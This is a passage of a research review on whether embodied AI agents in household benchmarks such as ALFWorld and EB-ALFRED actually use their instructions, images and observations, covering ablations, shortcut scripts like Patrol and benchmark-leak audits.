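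Agents with higher adherence scores did not always complete more tasks, so attention to the right sentence is at best indirect evidence that an agent uses it. In seen rooms, MOCA attended to the correct step less often than the original agent but completed about five times as many tasks. Chiang and colleagues then gave MOCA a counter that pointed to the current instruction and reduced its attention to the others. With a perfect counter, the adherence score rose to 0.99, but success in seen rooms fell from 19.2% to 6.2%. They suggest that the agent may need information from neighbouring instructions. When the agent learned to update the counter with the help of an extra training signal, the score was 0.78 and success was 19.5%. They present this as an improvement over MOCA, but the gain of 0.3 percentage points is only two or three tasks out of 820.

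### When the task reads "xxxx"

ALFWorld gives agents no step-by-step instructions, so an agent has no other instructions to follow if the goal sentence is removed. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 150 moments from the middle of ALFWorld episodes and replaced the task with "xxxx" everywhere it appeared. They left the history, the current observation and the list of admissible actions unchanged. They prompted each model to think and then give either an action or a question for the user. Each model answered ten times at each moment.

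OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July 2026, acted in 81.3% of its responses and asked about the task in the other 18.7%. The four other models acted in 73% to 98.5% of theirs. In many of these responses, the model noted that the task was missing and then acted anyway. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 93% of the responses in which it acted.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the moments by whether the context suggested a next step. If an agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, opening the safe is an obvious continuation. If it has picked up the phone but has no destination yet, the choice is open. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses where the context suggested a step and in 28.9% where the choice was open. Qwen3-8B acted in at least 95% of its responses in both cases. GPT-5.6-Sol, the stronger model, seems to have asked mainly when it had no good guess.

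It is also hard to say that continuing was wrong. The history came from an agent pursuing a real task, so it contains clues to that task. A person standing in front of a safe with a phone in their hand might well open the safe too. Removing the sentence therefore left some information about the request, and the results show only that an agent can sometimes act without a readable task.

The 81.3% figure covers single actions, whether or not they suited the hidden goal, so it doesn't show that the model would complete the real task and is not a blind ceiling for ALFWorld. At the start of an episode, an agent without the instruction has no helpful history and would have to guess the object, what to do to it and where to put it. It could act at every step and almost never bring about the requested state.

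Liu and colleagues ran whole ALFWorld episodes with the task cut down to keywords, so "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". When it could not ask questions, GPT-5.6-Sol completed 94.7% of episodes with the full task and 94.0% with the keywords. Qwen3-8B fell from 72.0% to 47.3%. The keywords often keep all the important information, so the large model needed the content of the sentence but not its grammar.

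In ScienceWorld, a set of text games about simple experiments, the researchers removed task information that the agent could not reconstruct, such as which result belongs with which box. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 35.3%. Allowing it to ask questions raised the rate only to 52.0%, mostly because it acted on the unclear task without asking. Of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full task but failed with the incomplete one, 59 contained no question.

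Chen and Chen also found direct evidence that a trained ALFWorld agent follows its task text. When they added a false location to the task, their strongest agent went there first in every unseen game, and its success rate fell by 26.9 points.

### What happens to the task during training

Removing the task leaves the agent with little to follow, so Liu and colleagues also replaced it with a different one. They kept the rest of the prompt fixed and chose a new task that could still be solved but for which the recorded next action was wrong. They fine-tuned seven open models on recorded episodes, with 800 training updates per environment, and counted at intervals how often each model repeated the recorded action.

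On ALFWorld, the rate rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 2.6% to 42.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. One version of Qwen3-8B was trained on responses that begin by restating the task. In one case, it correctly restated that two phones should go in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Some of this rise may be less worrying, because it may come from models learning to produce the recorded actions at all. A model that rarely produced them before fine-tuning would rarely have repeated them under any task. The final rates are still a problem, since an agent that follows its task should not repeat an action that the new task makes wrong. The rates also differ a lot between models. Qwen3-8B avoided the old action about six times in seven, so it would be inaccurate to say that it ignores the task.

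Liu and colleagues also averaged the attention that each word of the task received while the model processed a fixed set of responses. Over the course of training, this average generally fell and attention to the current observation rose, which is consistent with the swapped-task results. They acknowledge that later parts of the prompt can carry information about the task, so a model may still use it with less direct attention, which makes the swapped tasks better evidence.

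They argue that ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the recorded action, however it does so. If the history already makes "open the safe" likely, checking the task improves the prediction only slightly. To address this, they propose Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), which penalises the model when the task no longer affects its predictions.

For each training example, TPNLL measures how badly the model predicts the recorded response, first with the original task and then with a similar but different one. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model finds the response more probable. Call the two values L_orig and L_swap. Their ratio is

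ρ = L_swap / (L_orig + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means that the response fits the original task much better than the swapped one. A frozen copy of the model from before training supplies a reference ratio, ρ₀, for the same example. The total loss is

L = L_SFT + (λ / B) × Σ max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where L_SFT is the ordinary training loss, the sum runs over the B examples in a batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.3 in the main experiments).

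Suppose L_orig is 0.5 and L_swap is 1.0 before training, so ρ₀ is 2. If training lowers them to 0.10 and 0.12, the model predicts the response well under either task. The ratio is now 1.2, and the penalty before weighting is log(2/1.2), or about 0.51. If L_swap had fallen only to 0.30, the ratio would be 3 and there would be no penalty. Learning the response incurs no penalty as long as the task matters at least as much as it did before training.

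Liu and colleagues tested the method on task types they had held out of training. In ALFWorld, these were placing an object after cooling it and placing two objects. Average success across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop) rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On ALFWorld alone, Qwen3-8B's gain, from 54.9% to 59.4%, is about the size of the variation between training runs, but Qwen3-14B's gain, from 57.9% to 65.1%, is clearer.

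Swapping in similar tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in ScienceWorld from 25.4% to 32.3%, but with random tasks it was 24.7%. A random task may be so unrelated that the model already assigns the response a low probability, leaving little to learn from the contrast.

The level of detail in training instructions also affects how much a model depends on language. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 20 household tasks in a simple grid world, with instructions that ranged from broad goals to single steps. Removing the instructions lowered success by 36.3 points after training on detailed instructions and by 20.0 points after training on broad ones. A larger drop would be expected for detailed instructions because they give more help. Huang and colleagues also found that a separate model could predict the broad instructions from the image alone more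 easily than the detailed ones. When the image already indicates the request, as it also can in robot-arm tasks, training does little to make an agent use the instruction.

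## Testing whether the images are needed

A goal sentence can also suggest most of a plan, which leaves less for the images to add. Jansen (2020) measured this in ALFRED in *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* by training GPT-2, an early language model, on goal sentences paired with the recorded lists of commands that achieve them. A list for putting sliced lettuce in the fridge would include slicing the lettuce, putting down the knife and putting the lettuce in the fridge. Given new goal sentences and no images, the model reproduced the entire recorded list in 26% of cases.

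The share rose to 58% when Jansen supplied the starting location, which is the first command on most lists. The starting location is usually where the first object is, so supplying it gives away more than one command. In a task with a potato, for example, it would reveal that the potato is on the countertop. Both figures count partial matches, such as "lamp" for "desk lamp". With exact matching they were 22% and 53%. Jansen took the test cases from ALFRED's training portion, so although the goal sentences were new, the rooms may not have been.

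The 26% match rate is not the share of tasks an agent would complete, or the most an agent could complete without images. An ALFRED agent with a matching list still has to walk to the countertop and mark the potato's pixels, and the best agents of the time completed less than 5% of tasks in unseen rooms. Some lists that didn't match could still work, because they only swapped two independent steps or added a harmless one. Others put the used knife in the microwave instead of on the countertop, which doesn't stop the agent from getting the lettuce to the fridge. The model learned this placement from ALFRED's demonstrations, which often leave cutlery in odd places.

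Jansen's error analysis is more useful for judging what the images might add. Jansen examined 100 wrong lists from the model that knew the starting location. Of these, 45% contained a wrong location and only 4% a wrong object. Nearly a third were wrong partly because of faults in the data, such as a goal sentence that named the wrong object. The model also chose the right type of command, such as "pick up" or "heat", about 91% of the time. It had learned what to do and in what order, and its main weakness was not knowing where things were.

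### GPT-4o with and without images

EmbodiedBench made it possible to test plans made without images by carrying them out. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on all four of its environments, with and without images. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated from the published success rates.

| Environment | Tasks | GPT-4o with / without images | Change without images, in points | GPT-4o-mini with / without images |
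|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 56.3% / 58.0% | +1.7 (−6 to +10) | 24.0% / 31.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 59.0% / 56.0% | −3.0 (−11 to +5) | 32.7% / 36.7% |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 57.7% / 17.4% | −40.3 (−47 to −33) | 32.8% / 8.3% |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 28.9% / 16.2% | −12.7 (−20 to −5) | 4.8% / 6.6% |

Without images, GPT-4o lost most of its success in EB-Navigation, where it has to reach an object in small steps and turns. On the long navigation tasks, its success rate fell from 55% to zero. It also lost nearly half of its success in EB-Manipulation, where it controls a robot arm. That loss may understate how much the arm tasks depend on vision, because the normal prompt includes estimated object positions. If the text-only prompt kept those estimates, the agent still had information obtained through vision.

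In the two environments with high-level actions, removing the images made little difference. Yang and colleagues write that the text-only agents performed as well as the agents with images, or better. GPT-4o did perform about as well without images, but its results don't support the claim that it performed better.

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o completed 169 of the 300 tasks with images and 174 without, a difference of five tasks. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance, is

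SE = √(0.580 × 0.420 / 300 + 0.563 × 0.437 / 300) ≈ 0.040

or 4.0 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is 1.7 ± 7.9 points, or roughly −6 to +10. The results are compatible with images helping by 6 points, hurting by 10, or doing nothing. They show no benefit from vision, and they can't show that vision did any harm.

This calculation treats the two runs as if they used separate sets of tasks, but both used the same 300, and a task that is easy with images is probably easy without them. A paired comparison, which looks only at the tasks where the two runs had different outcomes, would probably give a narrower interval, but it requires the result of every task, not just the averages.

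The evidence that images hurt performance is slightly stronger for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 7.3 points higher on EB-ALFRED without them. The interval for this gain runs from just above zero to 14 points. The images may have lowered the smaller model's score, but one borderline result among the table's eight comparisons is weak evidence.

A text-only run scored 58.0% on EB-ALFRED, so the highest score possible without images is about 58% or higher, regardless of how GPT-4o used its images. The best model in the original comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.0% with images. A score in the fifties or low sixties is therefore hardly evidence that a model used its images, though it isn't evidence that the model ignored them either.

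### The subsets that should need sight

An average score could hide a drop in performance on the tasks that need vision most, which should be those that describe an object by its colour, shape or position.

| Subset (50 tasks each) | EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o with / without images | EB-Habitat, GPT-4o with / without images |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requests | 64% / 62% | 86% / 82% |
| Common sense | 54% / 64% | 44% / 52% |
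| Request within a long text | 68% / 70% | 56% / 58% |
| Colour or shape | 46% / 52% | 68% / 74% |
| Position | 52% / 46% | 36% / 34% |
| Long sequences | 54% / 54% | 64% / 36% |

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o completed three more tasks in the colour and shape subset without images than with them, and three fewer in the position subset. Across the two subsets, it completed 49 of 100 tasks both with and without images.

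The way Yang and colleagues selected these tasks may explain this. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which presents a method for checking an agent's actions before it takes them, they chose the tasks from ALFRED because the wording mentions colour, shape or spatial relations. But a request for the red apple needs colour vision only if the room also has a green apple. If there is only one, "find an apple" is enough. Selecting tasks by their wording does not ensure that the room contains a second object that fits the request in everything but colour or position.

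The only large drop was on long tasks in EB-Habitat, from 32 of fifty tasks completed to 18. That is hard to attribute to chance, even as the largest of twelve differences. One possible explanation is that an EB-Habitat agent has to find out for itself what is on each counter. Without images, it could try to pick up the object and read whether the attempt failed, but each wrong guess uses one of its thirty steps. Long tasks may not leave room for the several wrong guesses that short tasks allow. However, GPT-4o-mini showed no such drop, completing 14% of these tasks with or without images.

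Yang and colleagues also examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED, ten from each subset. They attributed 55% of the errors to planning, 41% to reasoning and only 4% to perception, compared with 33% in EB-Manipulation. Perception errors would be rare if the agent seldom had to recognise anything difficult, but also if it saw very well, so this is weaker evidence than the text-only run. The share of perception errors also depends on how errors were labelled. In 13% of the errors, GPT-4o stopped because it wrongly believed the task was complete. These did not count as perception errors, although a careful look at the room might have prevented some of them.

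### How text replaces the images

Jansen's model made most of its errors on locations. In EB-ALFRED, the simulator handles the search when the agent chooses "find an apple", so the agent mainly has to choose the right actions in the right order, which GPT-2 could already do from the goal sentence.

The agent also gets information about the room in words. Its list of possible actions depends on which objects the room contains, so the list reveals some of those objects. The feedback after each action lets an agent without a camera recover from mistakes, for example by putting down one object before it picks up another.

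Yang and colleagues measured the effect of some of this text on the fifty basic EB-ALFRED requests. Removing the feedback lowered success by 10 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those drops are only five and four tasks, so neither means much alone. Removing the ten worked examples from the prompt had a clearer effect, lowering success from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude to around 40% for both. For GPT-4o, removing the examples therefore had a much larger effect than removing the images. The researchers seem to have kept the images in these tests. Removing the images and the feedback together would be more informative.

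*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that receive images still need text telling them when an action has failed. The tasks were two mazes, a sliding-block puzzle and equations made of matchsticks. Normally, the model gets a message when it hits a wall or tries to slide a block into an occupied space. Without these messages, average success fell for all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the images still showed whether each move had changed anything.

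GPT-5's success rate on most of the symbolic puzzles was also much higher, often three to four times as high, when Wang and colleagues drew them with text characters instead of using images. The matchstick equations were an exception, probably because the characters came out distorted. None of these puzzles is a household task, but the results suggest why developers give agents text feedback and why agents come to depend on it.

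Failure messages help more when they state the cause. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) kept the images and commands of EB-ALFRED the same and changed only what three small models read after a failure. Repeating that the action had failed did little, but stating the cause raised success from 22% to 28% for one model, from 20% to 27% for another and from 20% to 24% for the third. All three had images throughout, so either the images did not show the cause or the models could not work it out from them.

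### The same chores with more searching

ALFWorld shares many of its chores with EB-ALFRED, but its agents have to search for objects themselves. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) lists GPT-4o's results from earlier work. GPT-4o completed 24.0% of ALFWorld tasks from images, compared with 56.3% on EB-ALFRED. When it read ALFWorld's text descriptions instead, it completed 78.6% of tasks in seen rooms and 83.6% in unseen ones. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks, since EmbodiedBench supplies ten worked examples, but the gap is consistent with agents needing to do little of the visual work in EB-ALFRED.

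Xu and colleagues' own agent, RoboAgent, gives better evidence because they tested the same trained model on both benchmarks. After training it on expert demonstrations, they compared two kinds of further training. With more varied versions of the expert data, it reached 41.8% on visual ALFWorld and 64.7% on EB-ALFRED. With corrected versions of its own attempts, it reached 73.1% and 64.3%. Training on its own attempts, which included mistakes it made while searching, thus scored 31 points higher on ALFWorld but no higher on EB-ALFRED. If EB-ALFRED required much searching, this training should also have helped there.

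The final version of RoboAgent completed 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks from images. With no further training, the same model completed 92.1% in seen rooms and 94.0% in unseen rooms from text. Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM* that ALFWorld's text contains information that is not in the image, such as identification numbers and the states of hidden objects. Even an agent with perfect vision would lack this information, so the gap of about 15 points can't be attributed to imperfect vision alone.

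The comparison also does not show whether an agent needs any description of the room. Some ALFWorld agents keep most of their success rate when the text observations are blank.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on EB-ALFRED have risen well above 58%, but the increase is not clearly due to better use of images. *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-4o, among the highest averages published for the benchmark. Without retraining either model, it adds a text memory that stores earlier episodes, lessons from failures, and which objects were in which room. GPT-4o had images both with and without this memory, so its gain of almost 19 points came from the additional text. The memory also grows from one task to the next, so an agent may start a task with notes on where things are. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those of an agent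 that has to start each task afresh.

Some newer models do well on similar chores without special training. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 40 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and OpenAI's Astra 29, while the three open-weight models completed between 4 and 8.

Some of the failures were unrelated to vision. In one task, a DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub", but the simulator counted the task as complete only if the soap was in "BathtubBasin". An agent could hardly tell from a picture of a bathtub which name the simulator requires. Gemini 3.8 Flash also put the soap in "Bathtub" at first, then moved it and succeeded.

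Nobody appears to have published EB-ALFRED results for the 2026 models run without images, so GPT-4o's 58.0% remains the reference point. The best score possible without images is probably higher now, because a stronger model should also be better at planning from a goal sentence, a list of objects and a report of each failure.

### When removing the images hurts

On other recent benchmarks, performance dropped sharply when researchers removed the images. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, wrote 1,200 questions about first-person videos of people at work in kitchens, factories and elsewhere. The questions cover topics such as what has to be true before an action can start and how to recover from a mistake. For the test without vision, they removed the videos and still images, along with any accompanying data derived from them, so that this data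 could not reveal what the images showed.

| Model | Full input | Without vision | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.99 | 20.07 | 16.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 19.42 | 18.76 |
| Causal Planner (trained by Lu and colleagues) | 45.28 | 22.90 | 22.38 |

Half of the question types are multiple choice with four options. On these, the models without vision averaged between 22% and 26%, about what they would get by guessing, so the questions gave them almost no clue to the answer.

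Causal Planner's result is the most reassuring, because Lu and colleagues trained it on a million examples that they had produced in much the same way as the test questions. It therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn any patterns in the wording that pointed to the answers. However, it was trained with the videos present, so it may not have learned such patterns even if they exist. Training a model on the questions alone, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench, would be a stricter test. The benchmark's questions are also about recorded videos, with no agent acting in a room, so its results don't carry over directly to household tasks.

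*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison with EB-ALFRED. Its benchmark has 870 simulated household tasks, in which the agent gives high-level commands such as "pick", "place" and "open". In the easier of its two modes, the agent can also ask the simulator to look for an object by name. But the simulator returns only a message that the command has finished, even when it rejected the command, so the agent has to judge the outcome from images. Many requests also leave out details that the agent has to discover, such as which dishes are dirty in "clean the dishware that needs cleaning".

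In this mode, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 42.1% of the tasks, the best result among ten models, while people completed 95.4%. When Wei and colleagues replaced the images with black ones, no model completed more than 7.4%. The strongest model still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution. It could infer much of the procedure from the request, as GPT-2 could on ALFRED, but this was rarely enough to produce the requested state.

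High-level commands therefore don't make images unnecessary by themselves, even when one of the commands does the searching. SCOPER differs from EB-ALFRED in that its text does not report failures and many of its goals depend on the state of the room. To estimate the effect of the missing reports, Wei and colleagues told agents that had images whether their last action had succeeded. Success rose by 6.8 to 12.4 points, at least three times the gain from revealing the true states of the visible objects.

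The 7.4% is only a lower bound on the best score possible on SCOPER without images, because the models weren't trained to work without them. A blind agent might do better by cleaning every dish in the kitchen, dirty or not, and a short script could test that.

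## Writing a script that solves the benchmark with almost no observation

A hand-written script can use a shortcut that a trained blind agent fails to learn, because the programmer supplies the routine. The ALFWorld agent that scored 0.0% without feedback in 2020 would have had to learn such a routine in training.

Coding models have also made scripts cheap. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had two of them write control programs for nine household tasks on a simulated humanoid robot. For the drawer-closing task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that push the drawer shut by replaying a fixed series of joint movements, without visual feedback. They succeeded in 99% of episodes, although the robot's position and the drawer's opening varied slightly between episodes. A VLA trained on human demonstrations scored 100% on the same task, but because programs without visual feedback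 did almost as well, that score is no evidence that the VLA used vision. At moving a plate between racks, Astra's programs succeeded in only 14% of episodes, compared with 65% for the VLA. Astra's 27 sessions, three per task, cost $296.

### The Patrol script

For ALFWorld, Chen and Chen wrote a script called Patrol. It works as follows:

1. Take the target object, the destination and any treatment (cleaning, heating or cooling) from the task.
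2. Rank the room's receptacles, meaning the furniture and appliances that can hold things, by how often objects of the target's class lay in receptacles of that class in the training games.
3. Go to the next receptacle in the ranking and open it if it is closed.
4. Check one fact, which is whether an object of the target's class is there. If not, return to step 3.
5. If it is, run the fixed sequence for the task type: take the object, treat it at the right appliance if necessary, and place it at the destination. For lamp tasks, take the object and switch on the lamp.

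In the bowl example, Patrol follows the ranking to cabinets 6, 5 and then 4, and finishes in ten steps. Eight of those steps are the three trips to cabinets, taking the bowl, going to the sink, cleaning the bowl, going to the destination and placing the bowl there. The other two presumably open closed cabinets.

Patrol solves all 134 games in unseen rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3% of them, although it has direct access to the state of the game. In seen rooms, Patrol solves 138 of 140 games (98.6%), and the expert solves 83.6%.

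Patrol failed two tasks. In one, the ladle was on the dining table, which was also its destination, and the ranking put that table after 27 cabinets. In the other, the remaining CDs were on a desk at the same location as the drawer where Patrol was standing. When Patrol tried to go to the desk, the environment replied "Nothing happens", and Patrol never looked there.

Like Patrol, ALFWorld's expert searches the usual places first. According to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), it follows a table of where each type of object is usually found. Agents that learn from its demonstrations are therefore imitating a search guided by that table.

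Patrol needs the instruction to know what to find, what to do to it and where to put it, so its success does not show that an agent could do the tasks without the instruction. It also plays the text games, so it never has to recognise a bowl in an image.

### The fact is also in the action list

Patrol checks only one fact, and it can get that fact from the list of admissible actions instead of the observation. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this list contains exactly the actions whose preconditions hold, so "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only when the agent can take the bowl from that cabinet.

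Chen and Chen made a second version of Patrol that ignores the observation and looks for this entry instead. It also solves all 134 unseen games and 97.1% of the seen ones. The blind ceiling for ALFWorld's unseen games is therefore 100% when the action list is available, so even a perfect success rate on them is not enough by itself to show that an agent read its observations.

To confirm where each script gets its information, Chen and Chen added decoys to the list. At every receptacle, the list now included an action for taking each object of the target's class, whether or not the object was there. The list-reading script's success rate fell from 100% to 18.7%, and it solved none of the heating or two-object tasks. The script that reads observations still solved every game.

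That script also has no way to tell whether its actions worked. Chen and Chen made each action such as taking, cleaning or placing an object fail with a probability of 0.3, leaving the room unchanged. They call these failures silent, though the game replies "Nothing happens". The script never reads that reply, and its success rate in unseen rooms fell to 33.6%. That is close to the expected rate, because cleaning and placing a bowl takes three such actions, and the chance that all three work is 0.7³, or about 34%. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens", the script again solved every unseen game, using fewer than two extra steps on average.

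### Finding out which input a trained agent reads

Chen and Chen's protocol, LOOKOUT, combines the scripts with two kinds of test for trained agents. One edits a single moment in a game, and the other disturbs whole games.

The tests of single moments used 1,376 states from games that the expert had solved, with edits that changed the correct next action. The edits added the target where the expert had found nothing, removed it where the expert was about to take it, replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", or presented a closed receptacle as open and empty. Each edit changed the observation alone, the action list alone, or both. Each agent answered every prompt eight times.

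The responsiveness to an edit is

R = σ × [π(A | edited prompt) − π(A | original prompt)]

where A is the action whose correctness changes, π is the probability that the agent chooses it, and σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. R is 1 if the agent follows the edit completely and 0 if it ignores it. Suppose an agent at cabinet 4 takes the bowl in all eight of its answers. After the bowl disappears from the observation, it still tries to take the bowl in two of eight. Since the edit should make taking less likely, R = −(0.25 − 1) = 0.75.

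If an agent relies on the observation, editing only the observation should change its answers about as much as editing both the observation and the action list. The same holds for the action list. As a control, Chen and Chen added an irrelevant object or reordered the list. These edits changed the answers of the strongest agent, GiGPO-7B, about as much as repeating the unedited prompt did, so its larger responses to other edits don't just show that any change to the prompt confuses it.

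Each whole-game test empties every observation, adds the decoys, does both, makes actions fail silently, or adds a hint about the target's location to the task. The agents are two small Qwen2.5 language models and four versions of them trained with reinforcement learning (PPO, GRPO or GiGPO). The table shows success in unseen games and, in the last column, average responsiveness to edits to the observation and to the list.

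| Agent | Normal | Empty observations | Decoys | Both | Silent failures | False hint | Responsiveness, observation / list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 41.8% | 34.3% | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 0.31 / 0.34 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 0.24 / 0.44 |
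| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% | 3.0% | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% | 64.9% | 0.50 / 0.25 |

GiGPO-7B can usually work from either its observations or the list. It loses 17 points when its observations are empty and 8 when the list contains decoys, but 68 when both happen. The single-moment edits confirm that it uses both inputs and responds more strongly to the observation.

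GiGPO-1.5B, trained with the same method from a smaller model, responds more strongly to the list. GRPO-1.5B responds about equally to both but keeps less than a third of its success without observations. Success rates alone would not have shown these differences.

The losses from the two disturbances are not directly comparable, however. Emptying the observations removes everything in them, including reports of whether actions worked, while the decoys hide only the target's location. The rest of the command list still changes with the state of the game, so an agent can tell that it is holding something because commands to put it down appear. GiGPO-7B's larger loss without observations therefore doesn't prove that it relies on them more to find the target.

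### Failed actions and false hints

When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens" and changed the list to match, GiGPO-7B almost always continued to its next step. Its responsiveness was 0.03, compared with 0.30 for GRPO-1.5B and below 0.1 for every other agent. In whole games, GiGPO-7B immediately retried an action that had silently failed in only 13 of 403 cases.

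The agent still completed 87.3% of the games with silent failures. It usually detected the problem later, when its next planned action was not available, and then took 7.4 extra steps per game to recover. The agent can therefore cope with failure, but slowly and with help from the action list.

Ignoring the reply may also have an innocent explanation. In ordinary ALFWorld games, "Nothing happens" follows a command that is impossible or badly worded, and repeating such a command is useless. Training on those games gives an agent no reason to learn that a valid command might fail once and then work when repeated.

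The false hint lowered GiGPO-7B's success by 26.9 points, which is harder to excuse. Going first to the place named in the task is sensible, and a true hint raised success to 99.3%. But a wasted first stop uses only a step or two out of fifty, so an agent that then resumed its search should have lost very little. This may be because the hint stays in the prompt for the whole game while the agent sees only its last two steps, so it can forget that it has already checked there. Trained agents often revisit places. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* reports a location revisit rate of 31.5% for one agent that completed 89.1% of its games.

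### Disturbances the agents had never met

Chen and Chen point out that decoys and silent failures never occur in training, so an agent may fail these tests because they are unfamiliar. They propose training a control agent on games that include these disturbances. If it learned to handle them, the original failures would reflect a lack of experience. If it didn't, a lack of perception would be the more likely cause.

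This caveat applies to the drops in score. The fall to 23.9% with both disturbances, for example, may overstate how much the agent needs the missing information. The caveat doesn't affect the finding that ALFWorld can be solved without observations, because the scripts had no training. It also doesn't weaken the 74.6% that GiGPO-7B scored with empty observations, since those were unfamiliar to the agent too and it might have scored higher with practice.

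The single-moment edits are less exposed to the problem. Chen and Chen kept ALFWorld's usual wording and numbering, and a bowl in a cabinet is ordinary. Editing only the observation or only the list creates a contradiction that never arises in training, but editing both does not. GiGPO-7B's responsiveness to edits to both was 0.69, so it follows the state of the room to a large extent. However, all six models come from one family, and Chen and Chen ran each game only once per agent. Agents trained without the list may behave differently.

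When Chen and Chen deleted the list altogether, every agent solved zero games. GiGPO-7B, for instance, wrote "go to coffee table 1", but the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". The list had supplied the exact names as well as the state of the room.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, found the same effect. Before any training on ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B completed 11.48% of games with the list and 0.02% without it. Without the list, 98% of its steps led to no action, often because the command was malformed or impossible. The agent that did best with the list, which had been trained to predict the next observation, fell from 37.3% to 8.95% without it. These drops reflect both perception and knowledge of the right names, so decoys, which leave the names in place, are a better test of perception.

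### What earlier text games had shown

Researchers knew that lists of valid actions can reveal the state of a game before language models were compared on ALFWorld. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) studied an agent that played twelve text adventure games by choosing from such a list. They noted that the option "unlock box", for example, reveals that there is a locked box.

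In their best-known experiment, they replaced the text of each observation and action with its own fixed random vector, so changing a single word produced an unrelated vector. The agent could tell whether it had seen a text before, but not what it meant. It still did as well as the normal agent, or better, on eleven of the twelve games. Its average score was 25% of the maximum, against 21% for the normal agent. The exception was *Zork I*, where it scored 35.5 points against the normal agent's 39.4.

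This agent was trained and tested on the same games, so it could memorise which action had worked after which text. Memorising would fail in ALFWorld's unseen rooms, where many descriptions are new. Patrol succeeds there because its rules apply in any room. It treats all bowls alike and searches likely places such as cabinets.

In another experiment, closer to Chen and Chen's empty observations, Yao and colleagues reduced each observation to the name of the current location and kept the list of actions. The best score this agent reached during training averaged 35% of the maximum, almost as high as the normal agent's 38%. But its average score at the end of training was only 12%, compared with 21% for the normal agent. The list was enough for the agent to find good moves by chance, but not to repeat them reliably. In ALFWorld, where all tasks of the same type follow the same steps, the list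 is enough for a perfect score.

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) replied in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* that the role of text depends on what makes a game difficult. Sometimes the current observation leaves out something the player needs, such as the location of a lantern seen several rooms ago. A memory aid with no linguistic meaning worked well for this problem. When they gave the normal agent one extra input, a random code that stood for its surroundings and the latest description of every location, its average score on six games rose from 28% to 36% of the maximum.

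The agent's score fell to 21% without the part that read the text, when it had only the code. Every small change in the game looked like a new situation, so the agent could not apply what it had learned to similar situations. Even a perfect code for the true state of the game brought the score only to 22%. The loss varied widely between games. In *Zork I* the score fell from 51.2 to 4.1 points, but in *Detective* only from 288.8 to 281.3.

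So a result like Patrol's applies to a particular set-up, not to text games in general. The main difficulty in ALFWorld is finding the object, and the rooms are regular enough that a frequency table can predict where it is likely to be. The action list removes a second difficulty, composing a valid command. Yao and colleagues recommended testing agents on unseen games and not giving them lists of valid actions. ALFWorld, as it is usually run today, follows only the first recommendation.

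### Auditing another benchmark for leaks

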